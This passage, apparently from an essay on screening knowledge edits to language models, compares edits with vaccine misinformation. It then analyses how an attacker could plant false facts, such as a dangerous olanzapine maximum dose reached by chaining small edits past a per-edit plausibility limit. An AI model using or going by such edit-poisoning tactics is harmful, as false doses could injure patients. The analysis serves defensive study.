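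However, the comparison with edits is imperfect in several ways. Many of the damaging stories weren't false. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes the unflagged content as factual. The doctor had died, and the harm came from what the headline implied about the vaccine. If a screen accepted "a doctor died two weeks after vaccination" as an edit, it would be accepting a true statement, and the danger would come from what the model then inferred about vaccine safety.

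A separate group rated the headlines for plausibility and other qualities. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damages health. Plausibility did not reliably predict it, so the study can't show that plausible falsehoods persuade people more than absurd ones do.

Exposure also works differently, because a Facebook story reaches more people if more users share it, while an edit reaches everyone who asks the model about its subject, however strange the content. Facebook's moderation may also have kept the flagged stories' audience small, in which case part of the factor of 46 reflects successful screening. The method of multiplying still applies to edits. A developer can estimate how many users ask about a subject and how much a wrong answer could hurt them, multiply the two, and check the edits with the highest products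 most carefully, including those that look ordinary.

### What the screen leaves an attacker

A defender of screens can still argue that stopping absurd claims is worthwhile. An attacker who can choose what to submit will move towards plausible falsehoods, but some goals require an absurd claim, such as getting a model to recommend brain surgery without anaesthesia. An attacker who wants patients to overdose on olanzapine would have to settle for a dose nearer 45 mg than 300 mg. The screen reduces the worst harm a single edit can do, even if it hardly changes the number of false edits that pass.

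The reply is strongest when the threshold is low. A screen that refuses only the most extreme claims denies the attacker those options and rejects relatively few truths. Raising the threshold further rejects more truths, while the attacker can respond by choosing a slightly more believable falsehood. How much the screen protects people depends on the subject. A false quotation from a Moldovan politician can do all its intended damage without being far-fetched, so the screen does little to hinder a propagandist. It offers more protection against false drug doses, because the harm generally grows as the number moves away from the correct dose.

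A limit on each edit may not limit a series of edits. Suppose a screen accepts any new maximum dose up to 50% higher than the one the model currently gives, and scores each edit against the updated model. Starting from 30 mg, six edits in a row could take the maximum past 300 mg. Scoring every edit against the original model would stop the series after the first step, but it would also reject any maximum above 45 mg, even one that doctors had reached gradually over several years of successful trials.
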